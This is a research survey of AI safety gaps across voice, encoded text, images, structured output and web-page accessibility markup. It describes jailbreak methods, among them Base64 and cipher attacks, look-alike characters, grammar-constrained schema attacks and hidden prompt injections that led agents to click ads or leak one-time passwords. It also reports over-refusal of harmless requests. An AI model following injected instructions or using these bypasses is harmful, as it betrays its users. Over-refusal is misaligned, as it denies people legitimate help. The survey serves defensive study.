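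The selection of examples caused only part of the effect. After training on a random quarter of the recordings, the rates of harmful answers were 13.85% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 5.19% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Results could also be erratic, as with a third model, Kimi-Audio, which gave harmful answers to 5.38% of requests after training on a random quarter, 2.88% after a random half and 32.69% after a random three quarters. Repeating the training might therefore change the exact figures in the table.

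Roh and colleagues left the encoder unchanged during training, so the damage must have happened after encoding. In Audio Flamingo 3, audio training weakened the refusal direction in the later layers, while text training preserved it. The researchers think the two models differ because Audio Flamingo 3's projector compresses sound into a region far from text, while Qwen2.5-Omni keeps the two closer. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two models. The measurement inside Qwen2.5-Omni is also weak because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests, which left a single answer to compare with the refusals.

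Choosing the training examples least similar to harmful prompts lowered Audio Flamingo 3's rate to 3.27%, but Qwen2.5-Omni's still rose to 5.19%. A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests reduced harmful answers on this test to nearly zero. A company that fine-tunes a voice model would need to keep that prompt in every app it builds and test the result with spoken requests.

### What spoken replies leave out

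All these tests concern requests a model should refuse or information it should protect, but a person in distress needs a useful reply. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four chatbots the same first-person account of a quarrel that turned physical and left the speaker injured. They typed the account into each app and also played recordings of it by ten speakers, collecting 30 replies per app in each channel.

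| App | Typed: advised medical care | Spoken: advised medical care | Typed: median words | Spoken: median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 217 | 76 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 404 | 44 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 118 | 113 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 388 | 42 |

The account included a possible head injury, for which British clinical guidance recommends encouraging anyone with concerns to get medical advice. The drops for GPT and Grok are too large to be due to chance. The drops for Claude and Gemini, of five replies each, could be due to chance, although all four apps changed in the same direction, which makes that less likely.

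Shorter replies only partly explain why the advice to seek medical care was missing. GPT's spoken replies were about as long as its typed ones and still left out the advice nine times. Lee and colleagues also sent the recordings to the companies' voice models through their APIs instead of the apps. Every reply then advised medical care. Gemini's replies had a median of 45 words, so a reply of about that length is evidently long enough to include the advice.

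This comparison has some problems. The API models differed from those in the apps, and Claude's API can't take audio, so it received a transcript with measurements of the voice. Lee and colleagues also collected GPT's app replies through an interface meant for work tasks. More importantly, they graded only the first reply. GPT's spoken replies had a median of 26 words when they left out the medical advice and 140 when they included it. Some of the short replies may have been opening questions that would have led to advice in the next turn.

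Gemini asked whether the user was safe in 28 typed replies and 8 spoken ones, but GPT asked in only 4 typed replies and 15 spoken ones, so typing was not better on every measure. No model asked when used through the APIs. A company that builds a crisis line on a bare voice API can't assume the model will ask about safety just because it did so in the app.

### Risks that only the sound reveals

Sometimes the words of a request are harmless and the only warning sign is the speaker's voice, as when a child asks how to use a power drill. *VoxSafeBench* includes many such cases and tells the models in advance that the speaker's voice or the background may matter. A reply counts as aware if it mentions the warning sign and then either declines or answers cautiously.

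To find out why models fail, Wang and colleagues also described the warning sign in writing, for instance by adding that the speaker is a child. The table's last column shows the best result from three strong text models given the same description.

| Warning sign | Gemini 3 Pro, sound only | Gemini 3 Pro, written description | Best text model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 39.5% | 85.0% | 92.5% |
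| Child in the background | 42.5% | 75.0% | 99.5% |
| Slurred speech | 76.1% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Angry voice | 16.3% | 32.0% | 88.8% |
| Others within earshot of a private matter | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |

The difference between the first two columns is the part of Gemini's shortfall that comes from sound. For a child's voice, that part is 45.5 points, and the remaining gap between Gemini and the best text model is only 7.5 points. For an angry voice, putting the anger in writing raises Gemini's score by 15.7 points but still leaves it 56.8 points behind, so Gemini fails mostly because it responds poorly to anger, whether spoken or written.

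Failure to recognize children's voices explains only a small part of why models answer children as if they were adults. Gemini 3 Pro identified a child's voice 83.1% of the time when asked directly. Qwen3-Omni identified a child's voice 90.0% of the time but took it into account in only 0.5% of replies. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request in a child's voice as if an adult had asked.

Overlapping voices are another risk specific to sound. When Wang and colleagues played a harmful request underneath a harmless one, 62.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's harmful answers and 66.7% of GPT-4o-Audio's were to requests that the same model handled safely when it heard them alone.

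### Harmless speech that gets refused

Teaching models to act on how a speaker sounds could cause over-refusal. *VoxSafeBench* treats slurred speech as a sign that the speaker is impaired, for example when they ask how to start a car and drive away. But someone who has had a stroke or has cerebral palsy may slur every sentence and still be able to make decisions. A model that applied this cue too broadly would repeatedly question or refuse that person. Adults with high voices could similarly get answers meant for children. A fair test would need to include recordings of such speakers and count a normal answer as correct.

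Measurements of over-refusal in speech are scarce. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, GPT-4o wrongly refused 19% of harmless typed requests and 18% of spoken ones. In a separate test of requests to identify speakers, the deployed model declined 98% of the requests it should have declined, but complied with only 83% of those it should have answered, such as a request to name the source of a famous quotation. OpenAI's classifier for unapproved voices caught 100% of meaningful deviations in every language in the company's tests, but OpenAI acknowledged that it disconnected more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English.

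### Sound itself or a general weakness?

Most jailbreaks that work in speech work at least as well in writing, so they exploit a general weakness. Better refusals in text should therefore help both channels. Tone of voice makes some attacks more effective against certain models, but mainly those that already succeed.

Gemini's disclosure of private details and its failure to adapt to a child are a different kind of problem. The same model does much better when it reads the information as text, so the drop in performance comes from the switch to speech. Developers will probably need spoken training examples to fix it and spoken tests to detect it. Fine-tuning can create either kind of problem, depending on the model.

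The most likely reason voice apps leave out the medical advice is that companies set them up for short, fluent conversation. Voice models gave the advice every time through the APIs, so neither the sound nor a lack of knowledge seems to prevent it. If that is the reason, companies may be able to restore the advice by changing the app's instructions, without retraining the model.

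## Encoded text, pictures of text and structured output

A voice app changes the form of a request and often the length of the reply. Encodings, images and structured output can also change the form of a request or reply. Encodings rewrite data in another set of characters so that it can pass between computer systems. Base64, for example, uses 64 ordinary characters to represent any file, such as a photo attached to an e-mail. Text also arrives in images such as scans, screenshots and photographed letters. Blind people, for example, photograph their post so that a chatbot can read it aloud. Structured output puts the answer in a fixed format so that a program can read it and act on it.

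### Encodings that a model can read

Base64 has no key, so anyone can decode it, and capable models can too. That ability helps security analysts, because malicious software often contains encoded parts. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery* (2026) tested whether models could find "indicators of compromise", the traces that identify an attack, in disguised program code. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had a 100% detection rate when the code was in Base64, but failed when it was both encrypted and heavily disguised. A model that refused all Base64 would be no use for this work.

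In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that the same ability weakened refusals. They gave 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, in plain English and in several setups using Base64. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Form | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3% | 0% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the answer in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
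| Both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |

Each request accounts for about three percentage points, so encoding only the request or only the answer made almost no difference. Encoding both raised the number of harmful answers from one to eleven for GPT-4 and from none to twelve for Claude. Wei and colleagues infer that the words a model has already written influence whether it refuses. If so, the models' failure to recognise an encoded request only partly explains the harmful answers.

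GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the requests when both the requests and the answers were in Base64. But 91% of its answers were unclear because it couldn't follow the encoding.

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment called CipherChat. The researchers explained a cipher to the model, showed it sample harmful answers, sent it encoded requests and decoded the replies with a program. With the most effective English encoding, attacks succeeded 72.1% of the time on GPT-4 and 23.7% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged over 11 topics.

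GPT-3.5's lower rate doesn't mean it was more careful. For requests about crime in that encoding, 37.2% of its replies were unsafe, but only 48% of a sample of 50 replies made sense. If all the unsafe replies were among those that made sense, about 78% of its intelligible replies were unsafe. All of GPT-4's sampled replies made sense, and its unsafe rate was 68.3%.

CipherChat is weaker evidence about encodings than its name suggests. When Yuan and colleagues used the role-play and sample answers in plain English, 70.9% of GPT-4's replies about crime were unsafe. With the sample answers but no role-play, 1.0% were unsafe. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the role-play, which also works in plain English.

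### Why a better model can be more exposed

An encoded request succeeds only if the model can read it and then answers it:

P(harmful answer) = P(model reads the request) × P(model answers a request it has read)

Suppose a small model can read 5% of the requests in some cipher and answers 80% of those, so the attack succeeds 4% of the time. A larger model can read 95% of the requests and, because of better safety training, answers only 40% of those, so the attack succeeds 38% of the time. To be as safe as the small model, the larger one would have to answer only about 4% of the requests it reads.

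Many small open models fail to read common encodings. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Requests encoded in Base64 succeeded at most 1.5% of the time, and requests in ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, never succeeded. Removing the vowels, which leaves a request much easier to read, worked 9.0% of the time on Llama 3 8B. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 and that none of the models it tested could decode ROT13.

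In that paper, about 21% of Qwen2.5 14B's answers to Base64 requests scored above 0.3 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. *Fail-Closed Alignment* reports an attack success rate of 1.5% for what appears to be the same model. A vague or partial answer could score just above 0.3, so much of the difference may come from how strictly each study defined success.

Stronger models can read many more ciphers. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 1,583 harmful prompts, each encoded in several ciphers. At least one cipher worked for 81.3% of the prompts, but three or more worked for only 29.6%. Like the 79% figure for low-resource languages, 81.3% is the success rate for an attacker who tries every option.

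A model's capability also affects the quality of its answers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 decoded ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Complex ciphers made less capable models much worse at the task, but this loss, known as the "jailbreak tax", shrank as models improved. The loss therefore offers less protection against attacks on stronger models.

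*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) explains that it is hard to build a guard classifier that can decode everything the main model can, because the guard has to be cheaper to run. Otherwise, the developer could use the guard as the main model. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested the base models behind two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on eleven encodings and ciphers, including Base64. Neither base model recovered more than 2% of the messages in any encoding or cipher.

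Wei and colleagues called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A developer can partly achieve this with little effort, by decoding standard formats before the classifier checks them or by training the classifier on altered inputs. But an attacker can make up a new cipher. Checking the model's answer helps if it is in English, but not if it is in the same cipher.

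These attacks still worked on much newer models. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives examples of successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5, and concludes that harmfulness classifiers did not stop the attack on Claude or GPT. These individual examples show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works.

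Protection against jailbreaks now differs greatly between developers. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which covers requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak attempt in the test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The ranking doesn't separate encodings from other jailbreaks.

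### Refusing anything that looks encoded

A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything in an unusual format. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) describes models that refuse encoded text before identifying the task.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by testing 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes. The letters in each request were replaced with look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", and a message announced the encoding, as is usual in these attacks. The four models could decode 88% to 98% of the altered text. The table shows how often they refused.

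| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, look-alike | Harmless, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

When requests were written with look-alike characters, Llama refused harmful and harmless ones at the same rate, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Qwen still refused harmful requests three times as often as harmless ones. All four models would look about equally safe in a test that used only harmful requests.

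Zhang and colleagues also sent ordinary text with the same message announcing an encoding. The message caused most of the loss of discrimination in two of the four models, and the characters themselves caused most of it in a third.

Results also depended on the choice of characters. With Unicode's mathematical bold letters, Tülu refused only 44% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones. It was now too permissive with bold letters and too strict with look-alikes. Qwen refused 86% of harmful requests and 9% of harmless ones, close to its plain-text results, so the gap had nearly closed for this one model and alphabet. Mistral refused everything in bold because it couldn't read it.

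More training didn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues followed one published training recipe through its stages. The difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in encoded text. Encoded text improved about as much as plain text, so it remained about 34 points behind.

Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse look-alike text, which few people have a good reason to send. Refusing decorative letters too often would do more harm, since people paste them from social media posts. There is also reason to distrust some attack success rates. The automated judge they tried flagged 61% to 70% of answers to plain, harmless requests as successful jailbreaks, so they reported refusal rates instead.

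### How a picture of text reaches the model

A model that accepts images works much like a voice model that takes in sound directly, but it uses an image encoder instead of a sound encoder. The image encoder typically divides a picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, which the projector then converts. Neither process produces a transcript, so a text classifier checks only the typed part of an image request unless the developer also runs a program to extract words from the picture.

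*FigStep* (2023), an early study of attacks through pictures of text, suggests why the model's own refusals may also fail. Training teaches the model to connect a picture of a word with its meaning. But if the safety training used only text, the model may place the picture close enough to the text to understand it, yet not close enough to trigger a refusal. The paper describes the two as "only semantically but not safely aligned".

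The attack turned forbidden questions into pictures of text and added a harmless typed instruction. The paper concluded that the safety guardrails of the vision-language models of the time were ineffective against such pictures. The instruction also asked for an answer in steps, which, according to the paper, should draw the model further into the task. The attack's success therefore doesn't show how much effect the picture had on its own.

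A cleaner test gives the model the same request as text and as a picture. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) runs this test on four models and defines the modality gap as the attack success rate for images minus the rate for text. If a request works 20% of the time as text and 12% as a picture, the gap is −8 points, and the picture is the safer channel. The tests of three commercial models ran with the provider's guardrails off, so they measured the models' own refusals, not how well the complete service blocks attacks.

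The way text is rendered in a picture affects whether an attack works, because small, blurred or rotated text is harder to read. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) compared attack success with the distance between the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of a picture and its text. Attacks tended to succeed more often when this distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93.

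This seems to contradict the explanation in *FigStep*, since pictures that closely match the text should be the most likely to trigger a refusal learned from text. The study found that when pictures were altered to match the text more closely, the words became easier to read and the models refused less often. A model has to read a request before it can help with it, which can explain why a blurred picture fails, but not why refusals dropped.

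### Gemini's image safety figures

Google DeepMind reports image safety results separately in its model cards, the summaries it publishes with new models. According to *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, an AiNews.com report, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.6% worse on safety than Gemini 2.0 Flash when responding to images and 4.1% worse when responding to text.

The following changes, in percentage points, come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and its cards for the later models *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). For the Flash models, a negative number is an improvement.

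| Model | Compared with | Text | Multiple languages | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 |

The February card doesn't give a direction, but it labels the two increases "non-egregious", which suggests that lower is better there too.

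These figures show that image safety has stopped getting worse, at least on Google DeepMind's own test. The cards give only changes, so they don't show how safe the models are with images or whether images are less safe than text. A model that responds unsafely to 1% of images and one that responds unsafely to 30% would both score zero if they matched their predecessors. The image score was zero three times in a row while the other scores moved, which could mean that the test is too easy to register a difference. The test also isn't limited to pictures of text, so the total could hide a weakness specific to them.

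Google DeepMind adds that people reviewed the losses and found nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. The figures don't cover Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated October on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page.

Models can also give harmful answers as pictures of text. In a pilot, *TYPO* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Image on 400 harmful requests, each in two versions, one asking for a text reply and the other for a picture containing text. The compliance rate was on average 43.8 percentage points higher for pictures. The pilot classified responses only as refusal or compliance, so a picture that merely repeated the words of the request might have counted as compliance. The difference in how often the model gave usable harmful help may therefore be much smaller.

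### Structured output and the missing refusal

A program that books flights needs the date, the two airports and the number of passengers in separate fields, not in a paragraph of prose. Developers therefore give the model a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the values each field allows. In function calling, the model fills in the inputs, called arguments, for software that then carries out the action.

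Asking a model to follow a schema usually works, but it can still make mistakes. Constrained decoding prevents formatting mistakes by controlling which tokens the model can choose. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
2. A separate program checks which tokens the schema allows at this point.
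3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The system picks the next token from those that remain, and the process repeats.

If pⱼ is the original probability of a token and mⱼ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

p′ⱼ = mⱼpⱼ / Σ mₖpₖ

Suppose a pharmacy app requires the model to answer with a number of tablets, and a user describes symptoms that call for a doctor. The model gives a 96% probability to words that begin a warning, 3% to "2" and 1% to "4". The schema allows only numbers, so the warning's probability falls to zero. The probability of "2" rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 75%, and that of "4" to 25%. The app always receives a number, although without the schema the model would have begun a warning 96% of the time.

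The same mechanism can block a refusal of a harmful request. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) emphasises that the constraint changes only which outputs are possible, not the prompt or the model. Better refusal training makes a refusal more likely, but a schema that doesn't allow one still reduces its probability to zero.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, measured how far an attacker could exploit this. They first sent 520 harmful requests to GPT-4o in the normal way, and only six produced harmful content. They then used schemas to insert harmful content into the model's answer, followed by a field that allowed free text. The model could have written a refusal in that field, but it tended to continue the harmful content.

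A simple version of the attack put the harmful content in the schema, where a schema check could usually find it. A second version split the content between the prompt and the schema so that neither looked harmful alone. It succeeded 94.3% to 99.5% of the time on flagship models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with a guard that examined the prompt and schema together, it succeeded 75.8% of the time.

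The 1.1% and 94.3% figures don't isolate the effect of structured output, because they come from different models and because splitting up a request also hides it, much as a cipher does. Still, the attack's success against a guard that receives both parts shows that scanning schemas for dangerous words isn't enough. A classifier that reads the finished answer should detect the attack more easily, because the harmful instructions appear there in ordinary language.

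*The Dark Side of Function Calling* (2024), an earlier study, makes a better comparison by trying an attack through function calls and then moving it to the normal chat channel.

| Model | Function call | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 4% |

The paper proposes three causes. Models may have had less safety training on function calls than on chat, a developer's settings can force the model to make a call, and safety filters did not appear to check the calls' arguments. An automatic setting, which lets the model choose between calling a function and replying normally, addresses only the second cause.

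All three models are now old, and the table doesn't cover their successors, but researchers still study the channel. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) points out that schemas, arguments, tool results and error messages share one context with the system's safety instructions, which makes it harder for a model to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Providers have kept the features because so much software depends on them. Google's developer page for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists structured output and function calling as supported.

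### Finding out where a safeguard failed

Harmful requests in encoded text or pictures are usually thought to get through because the model or classifier doesn't detect them, whereas a model restricted to structured output may detect the harm but have no permitted way to decline. The distinction isn't absolute, because Base64 attacks worked far better in 2023 when the answer was encoded too, and function calls seem to have lacked safety training and filters as well as room for a refusal.

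A tester can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time. If a model classifies a photographed request as harmful when asked, but complies when told to follow it, failure to recognize the harm is not the cause. The schema is the likely cause if a model refuses a request in free text but answers the same wording under a schema.

The evidence that the gap has closed covers only particular combinations of model and encoding, such as Qwen2.5 7B with mathematical bold letters. *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted every attempt to disguise a request while GPT-4o mini did not, but a model that resists familiar disguises may still fail on a new cipher. Gemini's scores for images have been stable, but their actual level has not been disclosed. The schema attacks worked on nearly every request to the flagship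 models of 2025, and checking the inputs only partly solved the problem.

Schemas may nevertheless be the easiest of these channels to improve. A developer can add a permitted value that means "unable to answer", with a field for the reason. The model can then refuse even under constrained decoding, and the pharmacy app can tell its user to see a doctor. An attacker who writes the schema can leave that value out, so a provider that wants to protect its API would have to allow refusals with any schema a customer supplies.

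## Accessibility markup that AI agents read on web pages

In a schema attack, the attacker is the person who sends the request. An AI agent that browses the web also reads text written by strangers, who may hide instructions in it so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This is called prompt injection. On a web page, attackers can hide these instructions in the labels written for blind visitors.

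### How the accessibility tree works

As well as displaying a page, a browser builds an outline of it, called the accessibility tree, for programs such as screen readers. Each entry gives an element's role, such as link, button or heading, and its name. Many names come from words on the page, but a button that shows only a magnifying glass has no words. The developer has to supply a label such as "Search", often with ARIA, a web standard for roles and labels. A photo similarly needs a written description, called alt text.

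The outline suits an agent for much the same reasons. A page's code may contain thousands of elements, and Search Engine Journal points out that the tree reduces them to the ones a user can act on. The shorter list helps because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Agent software also numbers the entries, so the model can choose to click button 142 without working out where it is on the screen.

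Some agents rely mainly on the accessibility tree. According to SitePoint, Microsoft's Playwright MCP, which connects models to a browser, gives them the tree instead of screenshots, while most commercial agents use both. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it told site owners that Atlas uses ARIA, "the same labels and roles that support screen readers", and asked them to label buttons, menus and forms.

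Accessibility specialists, including Roselli (2025) in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, criticised this advice. HTML5 Accessibility found no matching guidance from OpenAI on ordinary HTML, whose buttons and headings already have roles without ARIA. Site owners may also fill labels with marketing keywords for ChatGPT, which screen reader users would then have to listen to.

Sighted visitors normally don't see ARIA labels or alt text. Developers also place some text off the screen, such as a link that lets screen reader users skip the menu. An attacker can hide text with the same techniques, or by writing in white on a white background. Comments and metadata in the page's code are also hidden, but they aren't part of the accessibility tree, so they reach only agents that read the code itself.

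Hidden text has already misled a commercial agent. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, hid instructions in white text and code comments on a web page. When a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise the page, Comet followed the instructions and carried out actions on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's email.

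### Forced clicks and stolen passwords

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) tested an agent that reads the accessibility tree. It ran on Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model used in the language studies. At each step, the software gave the model the user's request, the tree and a list of possible actions, then carried out whichever action the model chose.

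The researchers inserted a short text into the page and used an algorithm to revise it until the model was likely to choose the attacker's action. The algorithm maximised

P(attacker's action | prompt before the text + inserted text + prompt after it)

For each of five real websites, they optimised one text over 25 user requests and tested it on 200. On a tour company's site, the text made the agent click a banner advertisement 83% of the time. Success rates on the other four sites were higher.

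The password test used a single injected text, optimised on eight copied login pages and tried on eleven others. The agent sent the attacker both the username and the password on three of those eleven, and at least one of the two on six. But the scenario assumes the user has installed a malicious browser extension that can change login pages. Such an extension could often read the password directly, so the injection may add little to what the attacker can already do.

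The attack also requires access to the model's internal calculations, and the texts failed on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The forced clicks are therefore strong evidence about one small model but weak evidence about commercial agents. The researchers didn't compare hidden text with visible text, so the results don't show whether hiding the text helps the attack.

### Pop-ups with a matching description

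Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, attacked agents through both pictures and labels. They drew pop-ups that named the user's task and included an instruction to click. For agents that used the accessibility tree, they put a similar message in the pop-up's description. The table shows how often five models from 2024 clicked when a pop-up was on the screen. OSWorld contains desktop tasks, and VisualWebArena contains web tasks.

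| Benchmark | What the agent received | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Screenshot | 80.0% to 100% | 93.0% |
| OSWorld | Tagged screenshot and tree | 88.7% to 95.3% | 92.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Tagged screenshot and tree | 62.1% to 78.4% | 73.1% |

These rates are for an attacker who knows what the user asked for. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the OSWorld rate for GPT-4 Turbo with the tree fell from 91.8% to 34.4%.

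Zhang and colleagues also left the pop-up visible but emptied its description. The attack success rate fell from 91.8% to 68.1% for GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and from 62.1% to 42.9% for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The description therefore made the attack more effective, but the visible pop-up alone was enough for most of its success. They didn't test a malicious description on its own, so the experiment can't show which of the two is more persuasive.

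The accessibility tree seemed to protect the agent in some cases. When the pop-up was a fake virus warning, GPT-4 Turbo clicked it 90.0% of the time with only a screenshot and 58.3% of the time with the tree. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training on text helped the model when it received the warning as text. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) found that adding the tree to screenshots substantially reduced attack success for nearly all the agents it tested. A text accessibility channel may therefore be better protected than a picture of the same page.

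### Do hidden labels work better than visible text?

The closest comparison comes from Android phones, which have a similar accessibility tree. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, tried to make agents open the phone's settings and report its build number. One attack put the instruction only in the accessibility tree. Four others put it in ordinary content (a web page, a calendar entry, a note and a contact), and the last column averages their results.

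| Agent software and model | Hidden in the tree | In ordinary content |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 85% |
| MobileRun, Qwen3.6 35B | 65% | 69% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 31B | 80% | 80% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 35B | 40% | 20% |

Hidden text has no consistent advantage here. Each hidden-text rate for Mobile-Use comes from only five trials, so 40% means two successes. The attacks also differed in the user's task and the wording of the instruction, and either difference could explain the gaps.

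Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, found no successful attacks through accessibility labels (ARIA labels and alt text). They hid instructions in 140 web pages, using one of eight techniques on each page, and asked two models for summaries. The instructions affected 41 of Llama 4 Scout's summaries and 22 of Gemma 9B's. All the successes came from metadata, comments, transparent text and hidden scripts. If the pages were split evenly among the techniques, each technique was tested on only about 17, so a true success rate of 10% or more for accessibility labels remains possible. Every instruction was hidden, so the study offers no comparison with visible text.

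The form in which a model receives a page seems to matter. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested 100 injections from real websites, giving each page to 13 models in four forms. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when software had reduced the page to plain text, compared with 1.1% each for the page's code and a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The researchers think structure helps a model recognise that text was hidden. However, some forms may have left out part of the hidden text, and long pages of code often exceeded the models' limits.

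*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the content constant by showing the same page as code, simplified text, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. When asked whether a page contained an injection, GPT-6 Astra answered correctly about 91% of the time in each of the three text forms. But the benchmark includes only injections that also appeared in the screenshot, so it doesn't test text that is invisible to people.

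None of these studies isolates the effect of hiding the text. A direct test would use the same page, task and words, once in a visible paragraph and once in a hidden label. Without such a test, the claim that hidden labels succeed more often is unproven. Hiding the text still helps the attacker because sighted users and site owners are less likely to notice and report it.

### Injections on live websites

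Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 87% were invisible to people. Over half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page, and only one was in an image element. Many of the injections were defensive, such as instructions telling AI crawlers not to reuse personal information. Attackers hide text from people, but seldom seem to use accessibility labels to do it.

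Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two criminal campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One site posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attackers moved text off the screen or put it in metadata. Off-screen text can remain in the accessibility tree, because developers also position text off the screen for screen readers to read, but metadata does not appear there. When Zscaler tested its own agent with 26 models, four made the fraudulent payment.

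Sites don't always hide their instructions for AI agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared what popular sites sent to AI agents and to ordinary browsers in October 2026. Of 77 sites whose text for agents matched the researchers' list of suspicious phrases, 76 sent the same text to browsers. Separately, a major news publisher sent AI agents a bank's sponsored text that human readers didn't receive.

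### Browser attacks on Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test with 110 browsing scenarios and ten attempts at each. Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows the results without the product's extra safeguards and with "auto mode", which checks web content for injections and blocks dangerous actions.

| Model | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, auto mode |
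|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Of the 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1, 21 came after the system had switched to an older Claude model. The system switched in about 16% of attempts, and roughly 12% of those succeeded, compared with under 1% of the rest.

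The zeros are good evidence that layered safeguards stop known attacks, but weaker evidence that they stop new ones, because the attackers didn't adapt their text to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 earlier scenarios, yet it failed in seven of these 110 without the extra safeguards. Anthropic's attacks reached the models through screenshots or page text, but the company doesn't report separate results for the two, or for hidden and visible text.

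### Weighing the defences

One defence compares the accessibility tree with the rendered page and flags text that only the tree contains. This would catch an instruction placed off-screen. But it would also flag every image description and icon label, so the sites that had done most for blind visitors would cause the most false alarms. It would also miss injected instructions that are visible on the page.

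A screenshot can also contain text that people can't make out. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), models read text at 2% to 20% opacity in at least 18 of 20 trials. If the comparison uses a model to read the screenshot, the model may find the same faint text there as in the markup, and the comparison would then show no mismatch.

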